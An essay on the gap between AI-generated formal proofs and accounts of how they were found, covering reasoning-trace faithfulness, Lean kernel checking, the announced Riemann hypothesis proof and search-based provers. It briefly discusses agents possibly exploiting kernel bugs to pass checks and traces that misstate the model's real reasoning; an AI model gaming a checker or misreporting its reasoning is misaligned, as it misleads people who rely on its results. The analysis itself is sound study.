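# Can an AI system explain how it found a proof?

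## The difference between a proof, the search for it and an account of the search

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted assumptions, called axioms, by steps that the rules of logic allow. For most of history, people wrote all the proofs, and anyone curious about where an idea came from could ask its author. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write proofs too, including some of statements that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations. Software can mostly settle whether such a proof is correct, but readers can learn little from a correct proof about how the system found it.

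The question of how a proof was found became pressing in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day that OpenAI had written out its results in full in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, count hundreds more solutions to open questions in October. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, but published no ordinary paper alongside the proof, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the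 Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) presented an October result on a weaker form of the same conjecture as an exception among recent AI proofs because human experts had unpacked it, though they unpacked the proof and not the search for it.

### Three objects

The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², which can be proved by induction. For *n* = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose the claim holds for some *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the claim also holds for *n* + 1, and therefore for every positive whole number. This proof is complete, but a reader can check it in a minute and still not know how anyone thought of *n*². Different people could write the same proof after arriving at *n*² in different ways. One may have worked out 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 and recognised the squares 1, 4 and 9. Another may have laid pebbles in L-shapes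 around a growing square, or remembered the fact from school.

Those lines are the proof. The route is the sequence of events and computations that led a person or a system to it. An account is a description of the route that somebody gives afterwards, such as the pebble story told a year later. The pebble story may be true, or it may be a reconstruction, meaning a plausible way to the proof that the teller worked out later and may not have taken. A proof can have a gap in it and an account can be false, but a route is a series of events, so validity and truth don't apply to it.

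Proof-checking software deals only with the proof itself and does not come up with the argument. According to Asterisk, a mathematician using a proof assistant such as Lean writes the argument as code and in effect clicks a "verify" button.

The meaning of "proof" is sometimes disputed. De Toffoli and Duede would reserve the word for arguments that people can share, understand and gain insight from, which would exclude much of what AI systems produced in 2026. Under the older logical definition, a correct derivation is a proof even if nobody understands it. That definition has an advantage here because it separates not understanding an argument from not knowing where it came from, and solving one of these problems need not solve the other.

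Accounts of AI discoveries already exist. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. In it, Alpöge steers the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude makes a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is one participant's version of who contributed what. How Claude came to the suggestion is a separate question, and we need to know how a language model writes to see what an answer could look like.

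### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its weights) come from training on text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. The model writes everything this way, including proofs, and because of the randomness, two runs on the same problem can take different routes.

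Each run of the network passes through a fixed number of layers and then stops. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for search. It describes a search as a chain of states in which the problem *x* leads to a first state *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), that state leads to a second state *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on, until some state passes a test for having reached the goal. Under the paper's definition, the choice of each next step and the moment of stopping must both depend on what the search has found so far. A single run of the network can perform only a fixed series of operations, so it can't continue for as long as a hard problem requires.

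The model can get around the limit by writing things down. Once it has written "this fails when *n* is even", those words are part of the input to every later run, and the work can continue from there. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, can simulate any computation of *t* steps if it may write *t* tokens before answering.

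A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer. The argument about depth gives a reason to expect this text to contain part of the route to the proof, because a long enough search cannot fit inside one run of the network and has to pass its intermediate results through the text. But a good deal can happen within a single run, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the words play the role in the search that an English-speaking reader would assume.

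### Three levels of the route

Many theorem-proving systems are agents, in which a program carries out the commands that the model writes (such as running code, searching a library or checking a lemma in Lean) and adds the results to the model's input. The route to a proof therefore includes events outside the model, written reasoning, and the computation inside the network. Explaining how the system found the proof means something different for each of these.

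**Outward events** are what an observer could record without reading any of the reasoning: people's prompts, the tool calls, the files and the times. The stored record of a run is its log, which may or may not include the reasoning trace. An explanation in terms of outward events is a chronology. It can establish whether a person suggested the key lemma, or whether the agent had opened a paper containing the same trick an hour before using it. A complete log can directly contradict an account on points like these.

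Written reasoning lets a reader trace the history of a model's ideas, including the approaches it tried, the reasons it gave for dropping them, and the line where the decisive idea first appears. In August, Claude took about eleven days to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* presents a timeline of the run, with a running total of theorems, alongside verbatim excerpts from Claude's reasoning. But Anthropic selected the excerpts, so they are poor evidence of what the rest of the reasoning was like. The theorem had also been proved before, so the document is more informative about how Claude works through a large project than about how it finds a new idea.

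**Internal computation** consists of activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each piece of text. Suppose a trace runs through pages of failed attempts and then reads, with no preparation, "count the pairs instead". The trace shows where the idea appeared, but the activations determine why those words had a high probability there. To explain it, a researcher would have to identify the internal quantities that raised the probability, and ideally show that the idea doesn't appear when they are altered. Few people can try this because, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, the developers of many leading systems share neither weights nor activations with outside researchers.

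### Discovery and justification

Philosophers distinguished between an argument and its origin long before machines wrote proofs. In *Experience and Prediction*, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach (1938) contrasted the logical connections between thoughts with the way people actually think. He described real thinking as "vague and fluctuating processes" that skip steps a full exposition would need. In his account, the theory of knowledge replaces these processes with a logical substitute rather than describing them. The substitute is a justifiable series of steps from the same starting point to the same result. Reichenbach called it a "rational reconstruction", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

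Reichenbach's first example is a mathematician who publishes a new proof and presents the theorem differently from how they found it. Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" to mark this difference, and wrote that epistemology is "only concerned with constructing the context of justification". Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, draws attention to the word "constructing" because even a scientific publication only comes close to being a fully rational argument, and philosophers have to complete it. By that standard, a Lean proof comes closer to the ideal than a journal article does, because it leaves no step for the reader to fill in.

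Reichenbach also ruled out objecting to a rational reconstruction on the ground that actual thinking does not conform to it. This seems right for proofs. The proof about odd numbers is no worse if its author found the result with pebbles. But an account of how a proof was found is wrong if it doesn't match what happened. It is easy to confuse a reconstruction with such an account. Reichenbach remarked that people who see a rational reconstruction of their own thoughts feel that they only now understand what they were thinking. In this way, even the person who found a proof can mistake a tidy argument for a memory of finding it.

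Many later philosophers thought the line between discovery and justification was too sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes an older view that having a new idea is a leap logic cannot analyse, so all the reasoning belongs to justification. Critics of that view answer that discovery is an extended process in which people both develop and assess an idea, which would mean that some justification happens during discovery.

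*Proofs and Refutations* (Lakatos, 1964) follows the history of a formula about solids with flat faces, which says that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then two mathematicians, looking at crystals with other crystals enclosed in them, thought of a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The attempted proof and its counterexamples led to a narrower theorem about "simple" solids whose faces have no holes, and a pupil in Lakatos's dialogue concludes that "one does not prove what one has set out to prove". Someone who reads only the final version won't learn that the word "simple" was added because of the hollow cube.

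An AI agent does something similar when it sends a draft lemma to Lean, gets an error message and weakens the lemma. The two contexts are therefore poor names for successive stages of work. They can still serve as names for two questions about the same work, whether the argument holds and how it came about, and the agent's log would contain evidence on both.

### Valid and faithful

A reader can judge a reasoning trace in the same two ways, as an argument or as a record. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. An account given afterwards can be called faithful in the same sense.

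Simplifying the fraction 16/64, a school exercise, shows how one of the properties can hold without another. The correct method is to divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1/4. A well-known mistake, striking out the 6 in each number, also gives 1/4, but only by luck. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 as well, when the answer is 1/2. Suppose one could look inside the network and see which method produced the answer.

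| | The computation divided by 16 | The computation struck out the sixes |
|---|---|---|
| **The model writes "divide top and bottom by 16"** | valid and faithful | valid and unfaithful |
| **The model writes "strike out the sixes"** | invalid and unfaithful | invalid and faithful |

The answer is 1/4 in all four cases, so marking the answer cannot tell them apart. Marking the working separates the upper row from the lower, but separating the left column from the right requires evidence about the computation. Two columns are also not really enough. The fraction is a famous curiosity, so a model might produce 1/4 because the answer was in its training text, and then neither piece of writing would be faithful.

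For someone who wants to know how the model works, a faithful but invalid trace is more useful than a valid but unfaithful one, because it exposes a bad method that will go wrong on the next fraction. Mathematicians who want a theorem have the opposite preference. A proof assistant serves them by rejecting invalid traces and accepting valid ones, whatever the computation was.

Validity is also the easier property to score. Nwadike and colleagues suggest two measures: the average share of steps that pass a check, and the share of traces in which every step passes. A ten-step trace with one error scores 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second. Every step of a proof must be valid, but in a record of a search, the faulty step may be the most useful one if it is the false lemma whose repair led to the theorem.

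Faithfulness has no such step-by-step checker. Nwadike and colleagues instead propose changing a step in the trace that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. In the exercise, one would change "64 ÷ 16 = 4" to "64 ÷ 16 = 5" and let the model continue. If it still writes 1/4, the division probably didn't produce the answer, though the model may also have noticed the mistake and corrected for it.

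## What a proof checker certifies and what it cannot see

Validity does have a step-by-step checker, and the proof about odd numbers is short enough to follow all the way through it. In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def oddSum : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq_sq (n : ℕ) : oddSum n = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp [oddSum]
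  | succ n ih =>
    rw [oddSum, ih]
    ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the mathematics library that Lean's users maintain. The next three lines define `oddSum`: the sum of no odd numbers is 0, and the sum of the first *n* + 1 odd numbers is the sum of the first *n* plus 2*n* + 1. The natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so this induction does too. The statement is the text between `theorem` and `:=`, and it means that `oddSum n` equals *n*² for every *n*.

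The script after `by` consists of tactics, which are commands to programs that build proofs. `induction` splits the task into the case of 0 and the step from *n* to *n* + 1. In the second case, `ih` is the assumption that the claim holds for *n*. `rw` replaces `oddSum (n + 1)` with its definition and then `oddSum n` with *n*², and `ring` does the remaining algebra.

Running the tactics in this script produces a proof term, an expression in Lean's formal language. The kernel, the small program that gives the verdict, checks that term and never receives the script. In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers. The term here has two main parts: a proof of `oddSum 0 = 0 ^ 2`, and a function that takes any *n*, together with any proof that `oddSum n = n ^ 2`, and returns a proof that `oddSum (n + 1) = (n + 1) ^ 2`.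 Lean's induction principle combines them into a proof for every *n*. The kernel works out the type of each piece, checks that the pieces fit together and compares the type of the whole with the statement. If the definition had 2*n* + 3 by mistake, the function would need a proof that *n*² + 2*n* + 3 = (*n* + 1)², which is false, so the kernel would reject any term offered as that proof.

Authors can have the software generate most of the proof term. For example, the Lean website has a one-line proof that a factorial is always positive, which starts an induction and leaves both cases to an automated tactic called `grind`. A file can therefore contain a complete proof whose individual steps its author never wrote or read.

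A term can also depend on assumptions. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom, including the theorem to be proved, and the kernel will then accept a proof that just cites that axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three: `propext`, under which equivalent statements are equal; `Quot.sound`, which lets equivalent objects count as one; and `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice. If the author has left a proof unfinished by writing `sorry` in place of a step, the list includes an additional axiom.

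### Whether the statement is the right one

All this establishes that the term proves the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explicitly says that Lean cannot establish this. Someone has to read the definition of `oddSum` and confirm that it adds up odd numbers. If the definition had been `oddSum n = n ^ 2`, the theorem line would look the same, and the proof would be trivial.

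Mistakes of this sort can be hard to spot. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

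Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the theorem in words? Does Lean accept the file without errors? Is the theorem that Lean checked really the one a reader sees in the file? And does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel? OpenAI's October release shows why the first question matters. About 290 of its papers came with Lean code, and by Buzzard's count, the code in around 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper was about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

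Long definitions make it harder for a person to check that a formal statement is right. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

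The last of the four questions became pressing in 2026, when AI systems became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls the worry that an agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a hard proof, but Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Lean now also ships with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's heavy supervision. Con-leche's own proof has passed Lean's official kernel, and nobody has to rely on con-leche alone,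 so checking a proof by Claude doesn't have to depend solely on a checker Claude wrote.

### Many routes to one proof

Suppose three people submit the Lean file above. One guessed the pattern, one pictured L-shaped borders around a square, and one remembered a textbook. Lean builds the same term for each of them, and the kernel returns the same result. No improvement to the kernel would reveal how each person found the proof, because that information isn't in its input.

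The argument holds for any theorem. Let *t* be the proof term with all its supporting lemmas and *R* the route. For a given statement, the kernel's verdict depends on *t* alone. Bayes' rule gives

P(*R* | *t*, accepted) = P(*R* | *t*) × P(accepted | *R*, *t*) / P(accepted | *t*).

For a term that the kernel accepts, both probabilities in the fraction are 1, since the verdict would have been the same whatever the route. So

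P(*R* | *t*, accepted) = P(*R* | *t*).

Anyone who has the proof term learns nothing more about how the proof was found from the fact that it passed, because the term already contains that information. They can still learn from the kernel that the proof is valid, which matters when it has 17 million lines and nobody can check it in their head. Someone who hears that a proof passed but doesn't have the term may also learn a little about how it was found, because careless methods fail more often.

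The equation allows P(*R* | *t*) to differ from P(*R*), the probability one would give the route before seeing the proof, because the term may hold clues. Say the file contains an extra lemma that the proof never uses, named `gnomon`, an old word for the L-shaped border. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that before opening the file a reader gives the guessed pattern a probability of 50% and the picture and the textbook 25% each, and that people who used the picture leave such a lemma behind 40% of the time, people who remembered a textbook 10%, and people who guessed the pattern 2%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each route gives 0.10 for the picture, 0.025 for the textbook and 0.01 for the pattern. Dividing each by their sum, the reader should now put the picture at about 74%, the textbook at 19% and the pattern at 7%.

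Unused lemmas, roundabout constructions and notation from an unexpected field can serve as evidence in the same way. The weakest part of this argument is its figures of 40, 10 and 2. Mathematicians can roughly estimate such figures when the author is a colleague. I know of no comparable basis for estimating them for a language model, which could take the word "gnomon" from its training text without having used any picture.

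Some features of a proof term don't come from its author. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives the example of a one-line theorem about remainders that depends on two axioms under one release of Lean and three under the next. The file was the same, but Lean's library had changed, so the software used a different ready-made proof for a minor step, which added `Classical.choice`. A reader might have mistaken the use of choice for one of the author's habits.

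A written proof released with Lean code can differ from the proof in the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. When an AI system translates an argument into Lean, it can repair or replace steps, and the kernel then certifies the changed version. A successful check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is correct, much less that an account of how someone found it is accurate.

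### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

With the Riemann hypothesis, there was no written proof to compare. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which mathematicians define by the infinite sum ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and then extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum doesn't converge. The function's zeros, the values of *s* where it equals zero, determine how far the count of primes differs from a smooth estimate. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these zeros, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part ½. The generalised hypothesis makes the same claim for a family of related functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … Claude had produced a result on zeta zeros in August 2026, and on 20 November Alpöge released a Lean library that proves both hypotheses.

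The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions a day later. The statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already had one that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same raw proof. Two comparison programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers then accepted the raw proof in an exported form that could not run malicious code hidden in the source files.

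Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check soon after the proof was released. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind those theorems and found no errors.

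None of these programs received any prompts, dates or conversation between Alpöge and Claude. The exported proof would be the same if Claude had found everything alone or if Alpöge had dictated the whole plan. The main public source on how they divided the work is a four-page statement that Alpöge released with the library. De Toffoli and Duede raise a separate doubt about whether a proof that people can't read is worth having.

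### What Alpöge said about the division of labour

Alpöge explains in the statement why he published no paper. He had generated a text of more than 250,000 pages, which Claude called the "book". Its first theorem began with the observation that a real number different from ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. He thought it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable, so he released only the Lean code. He acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

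Alpöge says his own contribution began long before Claude. As a student, he planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every tool that might bear on it. In the recent work, by his account, he set the direction, steering from the simpler setting towards the real problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that after that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He mentions tens of moments that left him in awe and describes one.

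Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. If the system has *q* elements, one must show that the number *N* of points on a curve differs from *q* by at most a constant times √*q*. Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to do this. In outline, one constructs a function that is not zero everywhere but vanishes *m* times over at every point to be counted, as (*x* − 3)*ᵐ* does at *x* = 3. A function of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with repetition, so *mN* ≤ *D*. If *D* can be kept to about *mq* + *cq* for some constant *c*, then *N* is at most about *q* + *cq*/*m*, and taking *m* close to √*q* gives an error of about *c*√*q*.

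The argument depends on repetition, or multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Derivatives show whether a function vanishes more than once at a point, but a whole number such as 12 cannot be differentiated in the ordinary sense. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. They hoped that each lift in a chain would act as one extra repetition. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*.

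Alpöge adds in brackets, "And yet, what else could it be?" In hindsight, one can derive √*X* by noting that the multiplicity in Stepanov's argument is about √*q* and replacing *q* with *X*. That is a reconstruction in the sense of the previous section. Claude may have arrived at √*X* this way, or it may have tried several lengths and kept the one that worked, or followed some other analogy that nobody has written down. Alpöge was in a good position to report that the suggestion came from Claude and not from him, but he could not have determined which of these had happened by reading Claude's output.

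He also gives a timeline, which he says Claude "provided after a thorough search". The first entry, for 6 October, is a determinant related to Stepanov's method. Mowshowitz identifies this as an announcement by OpenAI, so the timeline starts with other people's work. The entry for 9 October is a divisibility fact about a special kind of curve. An attempt to carry over an identity from the finite setting follows around 19 October, then a definitive switch to a particular weighted sum over primes on 20 October. The last entry, for 16 November, is the generalised hypothesis. That day was a Monday, which fits Alpöge's remark that everything came together late on a Sunday night.

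The timeline is the nearest thing in the statement to a history of the search, but it's rough. The fourth entry has an earlier date than the third, and some dates end in a plus sign. Its reliability depends on what Claude searched. A timeline drawn from dated files and conversations would be good evidence of when an idea first appeared, but one that Claude reconstructed from the finished proof could look much the same. Alpöge originally had a longer, stream-of-consciousness version about finding the pieces amid "incredible confusion", but a mathematician he trusted advised him to get to the point. That was probably good advice for readers who wanted the mathematics, though it removed the part that would have been valuable to anyone interested in how the proof was found.

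A footnote to the timeline weakens it further. Alpöge writes that where Claude was the expert, he is more or less paraphrasing a "slop" summary that "might make zero sense". He apologises and says that the Lean code should be enough to clarify everything. In principle this is right for the mathematics, because a patient reader can work out from the code what each object is and what the proof does with it. But readers can't tell from the code whether an idea came on 9 October or 19 October, or whose it was. For those parts of the history, they have to rely on Alpöge's paraphrase of a model's summary.

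Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason to discount his praise for it somewhat. His admissions seem more reliable, since a mathematician gains little by telling colleagues that he can't vouch for parts of his own announcement. He says he has little mastery of the higher-rank theory used in the later steps, and he suspects that he built "strange suboptimal choices" into the argument. The second admission matters to anyone trying to work out from the code how the proof was found, because it suggests that the original library contains traces of his steering, though he doesn't know which choices those are.

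### What mathematicians have worked out since

The mathematician Terence Tao listed the proof on the day of its release as the least "digested" of three new results. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected that digesting it would take some time but noted that there was at least a human author to ask. Judging by his footnote, Alpöge can help more with the strategy than with the hardest technical parts.

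Readers of the Lean code had a map of the argument within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that draw the conclusion. At the centre is a sum over primes,

*G*(*x*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*x*/*n* − 1) − *x* log *x* + (1 + γ)*x*,

where *n* runs up to *x*, Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p* and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The subtracted terms remove the smooth growth. What remains is mostly a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows in height like *x* to the power β. If some zero had β greater than ½, its wave would eventually rise well above √*x*. The hard estimate puts a ceiling only slightly higher than √*x* on suitable combinations of such sums, over stretches of *x* that begin as late as one likes. A ceiling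 is enough, with no floor, because a wave that swings far down also swings far up. So no zero lies to the right of ½. The zeros are symmetric about ½, which rules out the left side too.

*G*(*x*) is the same sum as the one in Alpöge's timeline under 20 October. The timeline is therefore right about what the proof uses, which is some reason to take it seriously, though the match can't confirm the date. The timeline also shows how much the order of a proof can differ from the order of the search that found it. Everything in the finished proof depends on this sum, but according to the timeline, Alpöge and Claude settled on it two weeks into the search.

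The ceiling comes from the chains of theta lifts and a great deal of modern number theory, and people have made less progress here. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, but it proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for what is missing. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation from a single, similarly one-sided estimate, but does not prove the arithmetic bound behind it. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). By then the end of the argument was fairly well understood, but the part that Alpöge credits most to Claude was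 still largely available only as code.

Alpöge had predicted that others would shorten the proof quickly, and it took five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. According to Rubinstein's check, it proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. The short version is much better for studying the mathematics, but it is worse evidence of how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The rewriting will have removed many of the original's detours and odd choices, and any oddity that remains may have come from the rewriting.

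## How AI systems search for proofs and what record the search leaves

If a system keeps a record while it searches, nobody has to reconstruct the search from the finished code. How much the record contains depends on the search method, because a program stores what the next step requires, which is often less than a historian would want.

### Tree search over formal steps

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. It starts from a theorem statement in Lean. A language model is given the current goal and proposes six tactics. Lean runs each one, and every tactic that works leads to a new state with its own remaining goals. The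 states form a tree with the theorem at the root. To finish a proof, the system has to close every goal that its tactics create, such as both cases of an induction. Trying every sequence of tactics is impractical, since six options at each of ten steps already give about 60 million sequences.

The program uses three quantities to decide where to search next. The policy is the probability the network gives to each tactic. The value is the network's estimate of how many more tactics are needed to complete the proof from a given state. The visit count is the number of times the search has passed through a state.

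AlphaProof combines them with a rule from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, restate the rule for Reap, an open system that they modelled on AlphaProof. With AlphaProof's constants, the score of a tactic is

0.99ʰ + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *h* is the estimated number of tactics still needed after this one, averaged over the visits so far. *P* is the policy's share for the tactic, *N* is the number of visits to the current state, and *n* is how many of those visits continued through this tactic. The factor *c* equals 0.001 + log((*N* + 3201)/3200), which grows slowly. The program follows the branch with the highest score. A branch that looks close to a proof has a large 0.99ʰ, and the rest of the formula is a bonus for branches with few visits.

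Suppose two tactics work at the root of the search tree for the theorem about odd numbers: induction on *n*, and a split into the cases *n* = 0 and *n* > 0. The root has had 100 visits, so *c* is about 0.032, and the policy gave induction a probability of 0.6 and the split 0.1. Reap flattens such differences by raising each probability to a small power and rescaling. With AlphaProof's setting, a power of 1/200, the two probabilities become 0.502 and 0.498.

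| | Induction | Case split |
|---|---|---|
| Visits so far | 90 | 10 |
| Estimated tactics still needed | 5 | 6 |
| 0.99ʰ | 0.9510 | 0.9415 |
| Bonus | 0.0018 | 0.0145 |
| Score | 0.9528 | 0.9560 |

The program picks the case split because it has tried the split less often than induction, even though the split appears to lead to a proof one step longer. If this visit reaches a state where the estimate is a 17-step proof, the average estimate for the split rises from 6 to 7 steps and its score drops to 0.9456, so the program goes back to induction.

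The flattened policy hardly affects these scores. It matters mostly because it determines which tactics enter the tree. Under Wang and colleagues' sampling rule, again with AlphaProof's constants, a state needs about 2,150 visits before the network samples a second batch of six tactics.

### What the tree leaves out

A developer can store the whole search tree, including every state, estimate and visit count. Anyone who has the tree can find out when the search first tried induction, how long it spent on other branches, and how close it came to abandoning the branch that worked. The stored tree is about as good a record of the search's outward events as possible.

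The search tree is still an incomplete record, because tactics that Lean rejects never enter it. Reap keeps them in a separate log, and in tests of its final version, Lean rejected 65% of the roughly six million tactics it ran. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents a small open prover of the same type that also discards tactics leading back to an earlier goal. In a representative run, these made up 18% of the otherwise valid tactics. After the search, the prover tries to cut unnecessary steps. It simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic, and someone who reads only the simplified versions will miss steps that the search took.

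A bigger gap is that the tree contains no reasons. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO is a good example. For numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 that add up to 1, the problem asks for a proof that

(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) *aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ* < 1.

The proof applies a standard inequality between averages and then calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that tries to prove an inequality by multiplying known facts together. AlphaProof's network supplied this tactic with hints, which include the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c*, *c* − *d* and 1 − *a*. A mathematician can see why cubes might help, because the standard inequality reduces the problem to one of degree three, but that explanation is a reconstruction. The search tree would show that the network proposed this line and what else it proposed at that point, but not what made 1 − *a* a likely output. `nlinarith` also runs its own search, which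 the tree records as a single step.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, are more optimistic about records of this kind. Their prover writes no reasoning and picks each step from a fixed list of operations. They argue that it isn't a black box, since one can read the probabilities and the state at every step. They used these records to help explain why 101 problems went unsolved. The first mistake always came at the last step, and the model turned out to be receiving numbers that were one step out of date. When they supplied the current numbers, the system solved 191 of 218 problems instead of 117. They could locate the mistakes from the records, but they had to change the input and run the system again to establish the cause.

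Some tree-search systems do write reasons down. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved five of the six IMO problems in 2025. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) reports that the system's model writes a hidden chain of thought before each step but can't see that text at later steps. The model therefore also writes comments into the proof, which it can read later. A historian would need the hidden text to see what the model wrote before choosing a step, and the comments to see what it could still read afterwards.

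### Evolutionary search over programs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, look for mathematical objects rather than derivations, but finding an object can also prove a theorem. For example, a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch to find a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A computer can check that no three of the points lie on a line, which proves that a cap set of that size exists.

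FunSearch starts with a simple program and a function that scores solutions. In each round, it picks two earlier programs, favoring those with high scores, and shows them to a language model, which writes a new version. It then runs the new program and, if the output is valid, stores the program with its score. The published results took about a million samples from the model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents its system, also called AlphaEvolve, as a substantial improvement on FunSearch. The system edits whole files and needs only thousands of samples. Google Cloud now offers it to customers.

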